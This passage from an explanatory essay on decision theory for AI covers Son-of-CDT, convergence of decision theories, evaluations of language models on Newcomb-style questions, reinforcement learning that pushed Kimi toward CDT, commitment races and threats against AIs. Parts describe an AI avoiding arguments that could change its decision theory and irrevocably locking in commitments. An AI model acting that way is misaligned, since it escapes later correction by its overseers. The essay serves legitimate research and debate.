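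Son-of-CDT therefore doesn't rule out reflection leading an AI away from CDT, since philosophical argument might succeed where self-interested rewriting fails. But the interim rule can keep the AI from studying the argument. Suppose a CDT agent is deciding whether to study a long defence of EDT. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the defence will persuade it, and it expects to play ten games of Newcomb's problem afterwards, in all of which the predictor has already acted. If persuaded, it will take one box each time and, by its present standard, lose $1,000 per game. The expected cost of studying the defence is 0.3 × 10 × $1,000 = $3,000. CDT therefore recommends against studying it unless doing so brings some other benefit worth more than that.

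An AI behaves like this if it is sure of CDT, or if it maximises causal expected value and has no view about whether CDT is correct. An AI that wants to act on the right decision theory, whichever that is, has a reason to keep reading. Bostrom's and Christiano's designs both try to give the AI such a reason, but in both designs the interim rule can still affect the result by influencing what the AI chooses to study.

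Measuring which decision theory performs best wouldn't let the AI avoid philosophy, because it would first have to choose a measure. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) objects that many decision theorists have strong opinions about the best theory for Newcomb's problem without specifying an objective measure to rank the theories by. It proposes one, the expected utility of using a given theory within an explicit causal model of the problem, and compares CDT, EDT and a third theory on it. An AI that accepts a measure like this can calculate how the theories rank. But the disagreement is over whether to accept the measure, which the calculation can't settle, as *Winning isn't enough* argued about measures of success in general.

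### Like values or like beliefs

Intelligent agents with very different goals might still agree about physics, because evidence about the world leads them to the same conclusions, but few people expect evidence to give them the same goals. People who argue about whether the starting decision theory matters often disagree about whether decision theory is more like physics or more like goals.

A participant in the discussion where Wei Dai commented thought decision theory was probably more like values than beliefs. On this view, there is no reason to expect sufficiently intelligent agents to converge, because a CDT agent and an EDT agent would turn themselves into different agents. Another participant found this extremely unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence wouldn't reliably lead an agent to cooperate with copies of itself. The reply was that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to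 cooperate only with copies that its rewriting could affect. The objector accepted that convergence would be incomplete, but said the same is true of convergence among beliefs.

A coin that is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time illustrates the comparison. Three agents start out assigning probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0% to the coin being biased. They then see 16 heads in 20 tosses, which is about 47 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one.

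| Probability of bias before | Probability of bias after |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 0% | 0% |

The first two agents are now much closer together, and further tosses would bring them closer still. The agent that began at zero will never move. Agents therefore converge in groups, depending on what they ruled out at the start. The objector tentatively guessed that decision theories form similar groups and that all real minds will probably fall into one of them, but said that nobody has studied this.

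The analogy has a weak point. Coin tosses bring the first two agents to agree because the tosses have different probabilities depending on whether the coin is fair or biased. No run of Newcomb's problem gives similar evidence for CDT over EDT, or the reverse. Only argument could bring their supporters to agree, and it is unclear whether arguments push every starting view in the same direction, as coin tosses do.

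*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. If so, an AI told to find the correct theory is looking for something that doesn't exist, and its conclusion must come from its starting attitudes and the order in which it considers things. AIs that began with similar attitudes might well reach the same conclusion, but their agreement would give people no reason to think they had discovered the correct theory.

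### When nobody can check the answer

Even if there is a correct answer that good philosophy would find, an AI must be able to do good philosophy to find it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he was sceptical of any plan to make an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its builders couldn't answer themselves. He thought nobody in that position could reliably claim to know that a given computation would output the correct answer, though he didn't think the plan was impossible in principle. In his view, philosophical problems are hard because people don't know which procedure would solve them, and someone who knew the procedure could probably carry it out with fairly little computing power. He compared the plan to a program said to need a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

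Soares and Fallenstein point out that before anyone could design a practical chess program, people needed a definition of checkmate and the idea of searching a tree of possible moves. These let people describe perfect play even though no computer could finish the search, and extra computing power reliably helped. Nobody can yet write down an equivalent definition for decision theory.

Wei Dai has argued for the opposite conclusion. In his favor, human philosophers also work without a procedure they know to be correct, and most people believe philosophy has made some progress. An AI that had learned from people how to weigh arguments might do the same. But this doesn't answer the complaint about reliability, since people would have trouble telling real progress from a persuasive mistake. In his interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether the philosophical skill of leading AIs must lag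 dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. There are often good ways to check answers in those three fields.

DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that the difficulty starts with the first AIs to which people hand over these questions. He calls a concept a "wisdom concept" if people's views on it affect what they would count as a catastrophic mistake and nobody can clearly verify which of those views is correct. His examples include decision theory, what makes a belief rational, and how to act when uncertain about one's own standards.

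DiGiovanni illustrates the difficulty with an invented conversation between two copies of a very capable AI that shares its developers' goals. They agree to do whatever is best according to the most reasonable decision theory and beliefs. When one asks what "reasonable" means, they consider asking more copies of themselves to reflect on it, then realise they are already doing this. They try idealising their developers' recorded opinions instead, but get stuck on what "idealise" means. One defends its principles by saying they have worked in the past, and the other replies that the principles define what counts as working. He admits that the story is a caricature.

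His argument runs as follows:

- The first AIs to take over these questions will have some initial attitudes towards wisdom concepts.
- Those attitudes will eventually shape the decisions of the AIs that succeed them.
- Builders can't tell that an AI has attitudes they would endorse merely from its being capable in fields where they can check its work and showing no wish to seize power.
- If the attitudes are bad, handing everything over gives bad results, however much thinking the AIs do.

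The argument depends mostly on its second step. Son-of-CDT is one way that step could be true, because a CDT agent passes on its indifference to anything it can't affect. An AI could also lock in an attitude by accident. DiGiovanni imagines one that commits to doing what a maximally wise version of its starting self would have wanted, and defines "maximally wise" partly by its current rules for assigning probabilities. If it later rejects those rules, it is still bound by them. On the other hand, an AI could start out willing to abandon its other attitudes when it meets a good argument. Successors that inherited this willingness might outgrow a poor start, though the AI's builders would still have to decide what makes an argument good.

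Choosing human judges instead doesn't avoid this problem. DiGiovanni notes that which people make the decisions may depend on accidents, and that competition could spread philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merit. He doesn't claim that people must settle all these concepts beforehand, and he leaves open how much they should settle.

### What trained models start from

If starting attitudes matter, it is worth knowing which ones AI systems already have. A large language model picks up ways of reasoning about choices from human text and from later training. Because nobody writes a decision theory into the model, researchers have to test it to find out what it has picked up.

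In December 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors released a set of multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some test capability, such as working out what a given theory recommends. Others test attitude, by asking what the model itself favours where decision theorists disagree. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the questions to measure how similarly two models answer, and reproduces examples. In one attitude question, two exact copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma and neither sees the other's choice. A capability question asks whether Alice should put on a sleep mask before playing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An EDT agent who saw the million would take both boxes, so the predictor would leave it out. The mask can therefore gain her a great deal, because with it on she takes only one box and the predictor puts the million in.

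*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that, among the models of 2024, those more likely to take one box also tended to do better on the capability questions and on two general measures of ability. Anthropic later ran the questions on its own models for the system card of Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026. Agreement with EDT again rose with capability, almost linearly. Claude Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on capability but still disagreed with EDT on a fair number of attitude questions.

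This trend may occur because models that understand decision theory better are converging on the right answer, or because they are converging on what their training has in common. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* lists several possibilities, including that one-boxing is more common in online writing about decision theory and that the people who rate models' answers find one-boxing more thoughtful or cooperative. The trend alone can't separate these explanations, because more capable models have usually learned more from the same kinds of text.

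It is also unclear which theory the models are moving towards. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a member of the LDT family, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results. On this dataset, FDT almost always gives the same answer as EDT. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 denied that it endorsed EDT. Yudkowsky suggested that the questions were detecting a trend towards something that a test of EDT against CDT can't quite measure. To check this, a member of the team behind the dataset looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT. After excluding questions that also measured something else, 17 remained. EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of the departures from EDT.

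*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* also reports an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven took one box. When asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer.

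The arithmetic suggests that a model that switched to taking both boxes was reasoning from principle, although the author reads a switch as a sign that it wasn't. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01. EDT recommends both boxes here unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek did this calculation and chose both boxes. Grok 4 got about the same figures and stayed with one box, as a model might if it had learned "one-boxing is right" as a slogan.

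The same test included the Smoking Lesion, a case in which a genetic lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. CDT and FDT recommend smoking to people who enjoy it. On a simple reading, EDT recommends against smoking because it is evidence of having the lesion, though many defenders of EDT reject that reading. Every model that answered chose to smoke, and all but Kimi were very confident. Taking one box and smoking is the combination FDT recommends. The author warns that the wording may have influenced the answers and that a proper test would run each question thousands of times.

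### How training can move a model towards CDT

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model, by reinforcement learning on 32 prompts in which it played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. In one prompt, two market traders running on the same model each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. Each gets 1 point if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, that trader gets 2 and the other loses 1.

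For each prompt, the model made 16 attempts. The researchers scored each attempt by its move's average score against the other 15, then made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Suppose 12 attempts hold and 4 slash. An attempt that holds meets 11 others that hold and 4 that slash, so it scores (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15, or about 0.47. An attempt that slashes meets 12 that hold and 3 others that slash, so it scores (12 × 2) / 15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training favours slashing. This happens for any mixture of moves, even though every attempt would score 1 if all held and 0 if all slashed.

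The scoring compares attempts while the rest of the group stays the same, which is how CDT compares actions. Reasoning such as "my copy will do whatever I do" leads to holding, so training makes it rarer. Early in training, Kimi reasoned at length about the traders and called slashing the dominant strategy, but finally chose to hold because an identical copy would choose the same. The model could produce both lines of reasoning from the start, and training rewarded only the one that favored slashing.

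After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On 24 of the 130 attitude questions from the 2024 dataset that could be scored, it switched from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports. It switched the other way on only 2. Its opinions on abstract questions changed even though it had learned from rewards in a game and had seen no new argument for CDT.

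The researchers made the effect as easy to observe as they could, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that mirror the twin Prisoner's Dilemma so directly. Multi-agent training could have a similar effect on a larger scale, but the effect might be much weaker, and companies might easily reverse it with further training. For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100, so a company's ordinary training can evidently leave a model with a firm stated view.

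### From stated answers to behaviour

When a model answers that it prefers FDT, this shows only how it responds to that question, and small changes to the question can change the answer. After its training, Kimi answered 18 times out of 20 that cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational, up from none before. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, whose members mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi answered no all 20 times, as it had before training. Mentioning the forum seems to have led the model back to the arguments for cooperating.

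Some attitude questions measure more than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will lead another AI to behave more like a CDT agent, and the model must say whether the assistant is obligated to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 gave the answer counted as CDT, "no", in all four trials. But a model could easily answer "no" because it thinks assistants don't have to report such things.

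In the Kimi experiment, training on choices changed stated opinions, which shows that behaviour and opinions can be connected. The experiment didn't test whether changing a model's opinions would change its choices. A model at work is also unlikely to meet a problem labelled as Newcomb's. It might instead negotiate a price with another copy of itself and bargain as the people in its training text do, without noticing that the copy's choices are linked to its own. To learn which rule it follows in such cases, researchers would have to observe its choices in tasks that never mention decision theory. To test the claim that AIs repair their own decision theories, they would also have to let it design a successor, because the claim is about what AIs would build.

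## Why an AI may commit too early

An AI may eventually correct a bad interim rule through reflection, but the commitments it made under that rule still bind it. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that an AI can have good reason to make commitments before it knows enough to make them wisely.

His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about. If a rival has arranged things so that refusing costs $100 and paying costs $10, the agent pays, even if the rival did this on purpose. The argument has four steps:

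1. An agent of this kind gives in to a commitment it has learned of whenever resisting would cost more.
2. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitments, because the other will then have to adapt.
3. This gives each agent a reason to commit sooner than it would if it cared only about committing wisely, so it knows less when it commits.
4. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments, with disastrous results for both.

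The first step has an exception. A child who expects a bully to come back every day may refuse to hand over his lunch money purely because of the consequences. Kokotajlo accepts this, and applies the step to cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for worries about future threats to determine whether someone gives in.

The third step can be put in numbers. Suppose two AIs will share a gain of 10, and each can either commit to a demand today or think for a month first. If both think first, they split the gain equally. If only one commits today, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both commit today, there is a 50% chance that their demands clash and they get nothing, and otherwise they get 5 each. One AI's expected payoffs are then:

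| | Other AI thinks first | Other AI commits today |
|---|---|---|
| Think first | 5 | 2 |
| Commit today | 8 | 2.5 |

Each AI does better by committing today, whatever the other does, so both commit today and expect 2.5 each instead of the 5 they could have had. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot grows until one of them ends the game by taking the larger share. Both gain by letting the pot grow, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

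The result depends on how likely a clash is. If the chance of a clash is above 60%, an AI that expects the other to commit today does better to think first and accept a payoff of 2. The game is then a form of Chicken, and disaster happens only if each side expects the other to hold back. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he says he holds his claims weakly. He thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing disaster.

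### What it means to commit first

An AI can commit before learning of the other side's commitment even if it commits years later. Suppose one AI commits in 2030 to taking at least 80% of any shared gain, and another does the same in 2040 without having heard of the first. When they meet, neither yields, and having committed ten years earlier doesn't help the first AI.

The later AI can even be the one that effectively commits first. If the AI of 2030 can already predict that the later AI will insist on 80% whatever happens, the 2030 AI does best to plan on taking 20%.

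An AI can learn of a rival's commitment just by thinking, for example by working out what the rival's code will do. Two agents could in principle bargain without communicating, by predicting each other, which researchers call acausal bargaining. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is greatest in this kind of bargaining. An agent can't bluff because the others are predicting its actual reasoning, and any further thought might reveal a commitment that it would then give in to.

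An agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, because its policy covers every situation it might meet, including ones it has never considered separately. The policy may require the agent to ignore evidence when responding to that evidence would encourage others to exploit the agent.

Suppose an AI adopts a policy of refusing anyone who demands more than half, because it expects future partners to notice how it treats greedy ones. It later meets a partner that committed long ago to demanding 80%, without considering how others would respond. Refusing can't change this demand, but the AI refuses anyway and loses the 20% it could have had. It could have included an exception for such partners only if it had thought of them and judged the exception safe when it fixed the policy. Open-minded updatelessness is one attempt to let an AI add exceptions later, by judging its policy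 using the possibilities it is aware of now.

Kokotajlo writes that when he first learned about updatelessness he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why the problem is harder for an agent that is still learning mathematics and logic. In simple models, an updateless agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only facts about the world. It can write a complete plan that its later self follows without thinking. A real AI becomes better at reasoning over time. Its early self can't list the right response to every theorem it might later prove, so it has to choose a complicated program to run later, and that program will be more capable than the agent choosing it. Garrabrant compares this to people trying to direct an AI more powerful than themselves.

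### Two ideas of a fair share

Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AIs, both meaning to be reasonable, think briefly about commitment races. Each then rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard accounts of how two parties should divide a gain. When the AIs meet many years later, they are locked into a war.

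The two solutions can conflict, as in the following example. Let u1 and u2 be what AI 1 and AI 2 get. They can choose any division with u1 + u2 ≤ 10, but AI 2 has no use for more than 5, so u2 ≤ 5. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

The Nash solution is the division with the largest product u1 × u2. An equal split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while a split of 6 and 4 gives 24 and a split of 8 and 2 gives 16, so the solution is (5, 5). Moving from (5, 5) to any other division would not raise one side's gain by a larger percentage than it cut the other's. The limit on AI 2 doesn't change the solution, because an equal split would have the largest product without it too.

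The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from the most each side could get, which is 10 for AI 1 and 5 for AI 2. It gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here the fraction is two thirds, so AI 1 gets 6.67 and AI 2 gets 3.33. The limit on AI 2 now matters a great deal, because it halves AI 2's maximum.

| | AI 1 | AI 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
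| Nash solution | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 6.67 | 3.33 | 10 |
| AI 1 demands its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, AI 2 its Nash share | 6.67 | 5 | 11.67 |

The demands in the last row add up to more than the 10 available. If both AIs have bound themselves to accept nothing less, both get nothing, although each would have preferred either solution. If they have also bound themselves to punish bullies, as in Kokotajlo's story, both end up worse off than if they had simply got nothing.

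The two AIs clash because each holds the view of fairness that favours itself. If AI 1 had adopted the Nash solution and AI 2 the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they would still have disagreed, but they would have demanded 5 and 3.33, leaving 1.67 unclaimed. An AI that chooses its commitments by their consequences has a reason to bind itself to the solution that gives it more if it finds both defensible and expects the other side to yield.

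### How more thinking can harm the thinker

Thinking for longer before committing doesn't always help, and in some problems it makes an agent do worse. One such problem, "agent simulates predictor", comes from Gary Drescher. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run through all of the agent's reasoning, but it can still reason about the agent in general terms.

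Suppose the agent uses its extra power to work out exactly what the predictor did. It then takes both boxes even if it follows EDT, just as it would if it had looked inside the opaque box. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. It would have got $1,000,000 if it had settled on taking only the opaque box before working out the prediction.

Wei Dai's *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, which reposts some of his old mailing-list messages, describes two further variants. In the first, Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 steps of computation and predicts one-boxing only if the simulated agent chooses one box within that time. The real agent can compute for 10^200 steps, but if it uses them all, Omega will already have predicted that it won't one-box.

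In the second variant, Omega puts $1 million in each of a million boxes except the one it predicts the agent will choose. Omega spends 10^100 steps on the prediction, and the agent can use slightly more to decide. The agent wants to be unpredictable, so the extra steps may help it. A rule such as "always decide quickly" would therefore help in the first variant but could hurt in the second.

Dai also describes how an agent can accidentally learn too much about another agent. A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. A must decide within 10^100 steps, while B has vastly more. As B works out the consequences of each option, it is likely to simulate A's reasoning and discover A's move. Once B knows A's move, it does better by defecting. If A foresees this, it has no reason to cooperate either, so both lose the chance to cooperate because of B's extra thinking.

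In bargaining, the agent that thinks longer can lose even more. If A knows that B will simulate it and then accept whatever A's demand leaves over, A has a reason to commit to taking 9 out of 10. A would have no such reason if B stopped thinking before discovering A's demand. Kokotajlo credits Dai with discovering the resulting trade-off. An agent that thinks too long may learn of commitments that others made to exploit it, while one that stops too soon may make a foolish commitment.

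Dai's proposed solution, UDT2, is a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses both which program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. The agent interrupts its reasoning at intervals and evaluates which program would be best to become now. One candidate is always a program that thinks for another period and then repeats the evaluation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, A could turn itself into a program K that simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within some time limit. If B later works out that A has become K, B can see that A will defect unless B also becomes K, so B has a reason to cooperate even though it has simulated A. Dai thought it plausible that A would choose K, but he hadn't defined UDT2 precisely and said he wasn't very happy with the idea. Whenever the agent interrupts itself, it also has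 to judge the value of further thought using beliefs that further thought might correct.

### Fixing a policy at an early stage

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives a more precise version of choosing how long to think. He uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and improves these probabilities the longer it runs. Let P_n be its beliefs at stage n. The agent works as follows:

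1. It runs the inductor to an early stage f(n), which is much smaller than n. For example, f(n) could be log n.
2. Using these early beliefs, it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the later beliefs P_n as its input and gives an action as its output.
3. It runs the inductor to stage n, gives P_n to the chosen policy and takes the resulting action.

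In symbols, the agent chooses the policy p that maximises E_f(n)[U | policy = p], and then does p(P_n). Occasionally it chooses a policy at random to learn how well the others work. The early beliefs determine how the agent will use the later ones, but its action can still depend mostly on the later ones.

Suppose n is 1,000,000, the agent fixes its policy at stage 20, and the predictor in "agent simulates predictor" can run to stage 1,000. At stage 20 the agent can't yet tell what the predictor will do, but the predictor can work out which policy the agent chose. The agent's best policy is therefore to take one box, and it gets the million. If it had waited until stage 5,000, it would have known the prediction and taken both boxes. These numbers only illustrate the order of events. Demski's results concern what happens as n grows very large, and an actual inductor's probabilities at stage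 20 might be almost anything.

The same method can make an agent pay Omega in Counterfactual Mugging when a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even, replaces the coin toss. The agent pays as long as it fixes its policy before it can calculate the digit. Demski imagines a creator who builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It may have to fix its policy before it can infer that it exists, because once it knows that, it could enjoy existing without planting the flowers.

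Choosing f is difficult. If f grows more slowly, the agent fixes its policy earlier relative to n and can handle more problems of this kind, but it chooses with worse beliefs. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it includes no rule for where to stop. When Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for such problems at the very beginning, Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them.

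Richard Ngo later suggested adding an earlier stage, at which the agent would decide how to use the beliefs on which it bases its choice of policy. Martín Soto answered that this gives more protection against learning harmful facts, but leaves the first decision to an even less informed agent. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can know which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them or was lucky in its starting beliefs. Demski says an agent that ignores too much may hand control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that learns too much may miss chances to cooperate.

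When two agents of this kind bargain, the one that fixes its policy earlier may be able to make the other adapt. Each therefore has a reason to choose a smaller f than the other's, which can lead to a race. Demski expected their behaviour to change dramatically if they used different values of f, but he hadn't worked out how such agents would play against each other.

### Objections to the argument

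Kokotajlo argues that AIs may end up in disastrous fights over commitments even though people rarely do. People are bad at binding themselves. A person who swears lifelong revenge can usually change their mind, whereas an AI might make such an oath permanent by altering its code. An AI may also find it easier to prove that it is bound. Concern for reputation restrains people, but it may not restrain an AI that doesn't expect to face a community of powerful agents who would punish weakness or bullying. Kokotajlo adds that costly fights do happen among people, especially where there is no government.

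The point about proof can also count against Kokotajlo's argument, because the other side can refuse to look at a commitment. In Chicken, if a driver is visibly wearing a blindfold, the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replies that wearing the blindfold is itself much like a commitment, because the blindfolded driver has chosen to act on existing beliefs, hoping the other driver will see this and adapt. The drivers can still crash if each wrongly expects the other to keep watching.

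Another objection is that an AI hasty enough to fall for this argument would fall for many other arguments of the form "do this now, before it's too late", and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. His caution seems right, because each AI in the first table correctly calculates that committing today is better whatever the other does. An AI could be very good at science and engineering and still make that calculation.

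Yudkowsky argued that commitment races are a problem only for agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one insists on $6 or nothing. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other agent would average slightly less than the $5 it would get from an equal split. He would accept a demand for $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time, for the same reason. An agent therefore gains nothing by committing to a greedy demand, however early it commits.

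This response also reduces the damage when agents disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, AI 1 thinks AI 2's fair share is 3.33, while AI 2 insists on 5. If AI 1 agrees about two thirds of the time, each gets about 3.33 on average, which is less than under the Nash solution but more than if AI 1 always refused.

But the response removes the incentive to make greedy demands only for agents that expect it. An AI that committed earlier to a greedy demand, expecting everyone to give in, will keep making it and sometimes get nothing. The other side might also use the same method to punish anyone who doesn't share its idea of fairness, in order to make them adopt it. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such contests. His critics ask why agents with different starting beliefs would all settle on his way of avoiding them.

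### Whether there is any hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) accepts that an agent benefits from committing before it looks at the other side's commitment, but denies that this forces the agent to hurry. The agent can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided it commits before it simulates the other side and before it has used so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it and read its commitment. The essay argues that neither deadline is urgent for a superintelligent AI.

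Two careful agents might still commit to demands that add up to more than the whole, so the essay proposes a way to limit the damage. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything over 49% that the other takes, plus a further 0.5% of the pie from the other's share for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with x%, then x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x), so x = 47. Their demands exceed the pie by 2%, and they lose 6% of it in total but avoid a war.

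The second round of destruction is there to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who wanted only 30%. If it were wrong, it would still keep 49%, so it would lose nothing by trying.

Larger overlaps waste much more of the gain. If each agent demands 60%, the same kind of rule leaves each with only 20%. In the earlier example, where AI 1 demands 6.67 and AI 2 demands 5, it would leave them with 3.33 and 1.67, which is better than nothing but loses half of the gain. The rule also works only if both sides have bound themselves to something like it, and an AI that has already committed to all-out war won't limit its punishment. Researchers have proposed other ways to soften such clashes, including safe Pareto improvements, which change how the parties bargain without leaving any of them worse off.

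The essay's author became less confident in the main argument within days, and on 13 April 2025 put the chance that it works at 75%. The reason was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while deciding what to commit to. This risk seems serious for an AI still reflecting on decision theory, because much of that reflection would be about how other agents reason.

On 16 April the author described a second flaw, which might be fatal. Suppose an AI adds an exception to its commitment and agrees to yield to any agent that bound itself before realising that the AI would make this exception. By the essay's reasoning, the exception seems to have no downside. It can't encourage exploitation, because an agent that knew about it in advance wouldn't qualify, and it helps the AI avoid fights with agents that bound themselves early. But if every careful agent adds the exception,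 the agents that do best are again those that bound themselves without thinking so far ahead, so the race may return. The author still thought the rule for overlapping demands might stop small clashes from becoming disasters.

### Agents that think alike

If two AIs reason in similar ways, one AI's decision to stop thinking early is evidence that the other will stop early too. In 2009 a participant in a decision theory discussion pointed out that an agent can't assume it will gain by using less computing power, since a similar opponent may do the same. Dai later suggested that this could be a way out of the race to think as little as possible.

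Whether an AI commits too early depends on its decision theory. In the first table, suppose the other AI makes the same choice with probability p. An EDT agent values thinking first at 5p + 2(1 − p) and committing today at 2.5p + 8(1 − p), so it thinks first if p is above about 71%. A CDT agent commits today however alike the two AIs are, just as it defects against its twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An interim rule based on CDT could therefore leave the AI in a race that a rule based on EDT would avoid.

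Builders who relied on this would have to estimate how similar their AI was to agents they might never have seen, then decide how long to let it think before committing. Dai called this "a really hairy thing to have to do" and asked what the point of a superintelligent AI would be if people couldn't let it work such things out for itself. He took the difficulty as another reason to prefer an AI that can do good philosophy to one with a ready-made decision theory.

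### Whether any simple rule is enough

Dai had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that they have a good solution, even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even an informal one like UDT2. Dai also thought it plausible that everyone can do no better than try to win the races as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. UDT2 would be one way to try, but it might be far from the cleverest. Yudkowsky agreed that a basic problem remained, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

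Kokotajlo replied that no simple algorithm in the family of CDT, EDT and UDT2 may do well among many different agents who can learn about each other and rewrite themselves. He suggested that most people, with their untidy mixture of habits and principles, might do better there than the best such algorithm. He still hopes that a simple algorithm exists, but he suggests also considering other designs, such as an idealised version of a wise person, who could use decision theories as tools without being bound to any of them.

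He also pointed out that people don't start life as agents who care only about consequences. Evolution and culture have given them defences against exploitation, such as anger at unfairness, and customs for bargaining with strangers. An AI that learned from people might pick up some of these defences. The argument about commitment races would then apply to it less directly, unless its builders made it care only about consequences or it came to do so during training.

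Dai found this less reassuring, because people aren't very good at such problems either. Many give in to empty threats, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. An AI that learned from people, or deferred to them, might be no better. It would also face situations unlike any in human history. Kokotajlo agreed that this is a serious danger. He still expects AIs to handle commitments better than people do overall, partly because an AI could put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a good way to bargain. But the AI would have to adopt that restriction before it learned too much about those agents.

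## Threats against an AI that is still undecided

Unlike a commitment race, in which both sides try to bind themselves first, a threat takes only one side. Anyone who can harm an AI, and expects it to give in to avoid the harm, may be able to gain by threatening it on the first day it runs. Whether the AI gives in depends on its interim rule, even if a year of reflection would have led it to refuse.

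### Threats, offers and warnings

In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. A warning also mentions something bad that may follow, but the speaker won't bring it about to get their way. "If you run that program, the disk will fail" is a warning from an engineer who has inspected the disk, but a threat from someone who plans to smash it if the program runs.

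Whether a proposal leaves someone "worse off" or "better off" depends on the baseline it is compared with. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines, the normal course of events and the morally required one. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he won't tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counted the owner's proposal as a threat. Kiener reports that later philosophers criticised both his baselines and his way of choosing between them. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they normally are, yet is only making a poorer offer.

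*Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a threat as a sequence of moves. The threatener can do nothing, which produces the default outcome, or make a demand. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the threatener carries out the threat or backs down. In extortion, surrender is the best outcome for the threatener but worse than the default for the victim, and carrying out the threat is worse than the default for both. Traders also threaten to walk away from a deal, but walking away only returns them to the default.

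Researchers who study bargaining between language models have to decide which messages count as threats. Under the coding rules in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), a message that mentions that talks may fail is a threat only if the agent uses that possibility as leverage. Their example of a threat is "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further", which many people would call hard bargaining.

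Parties often disagree about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union thought it was that countries may station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. *Extortion and trade negotiations* also describes two people bargaining over food and water who will both die unless they trade. Their default could be death for both, or some trade that keeps both alive, since neither would let the talks fail.

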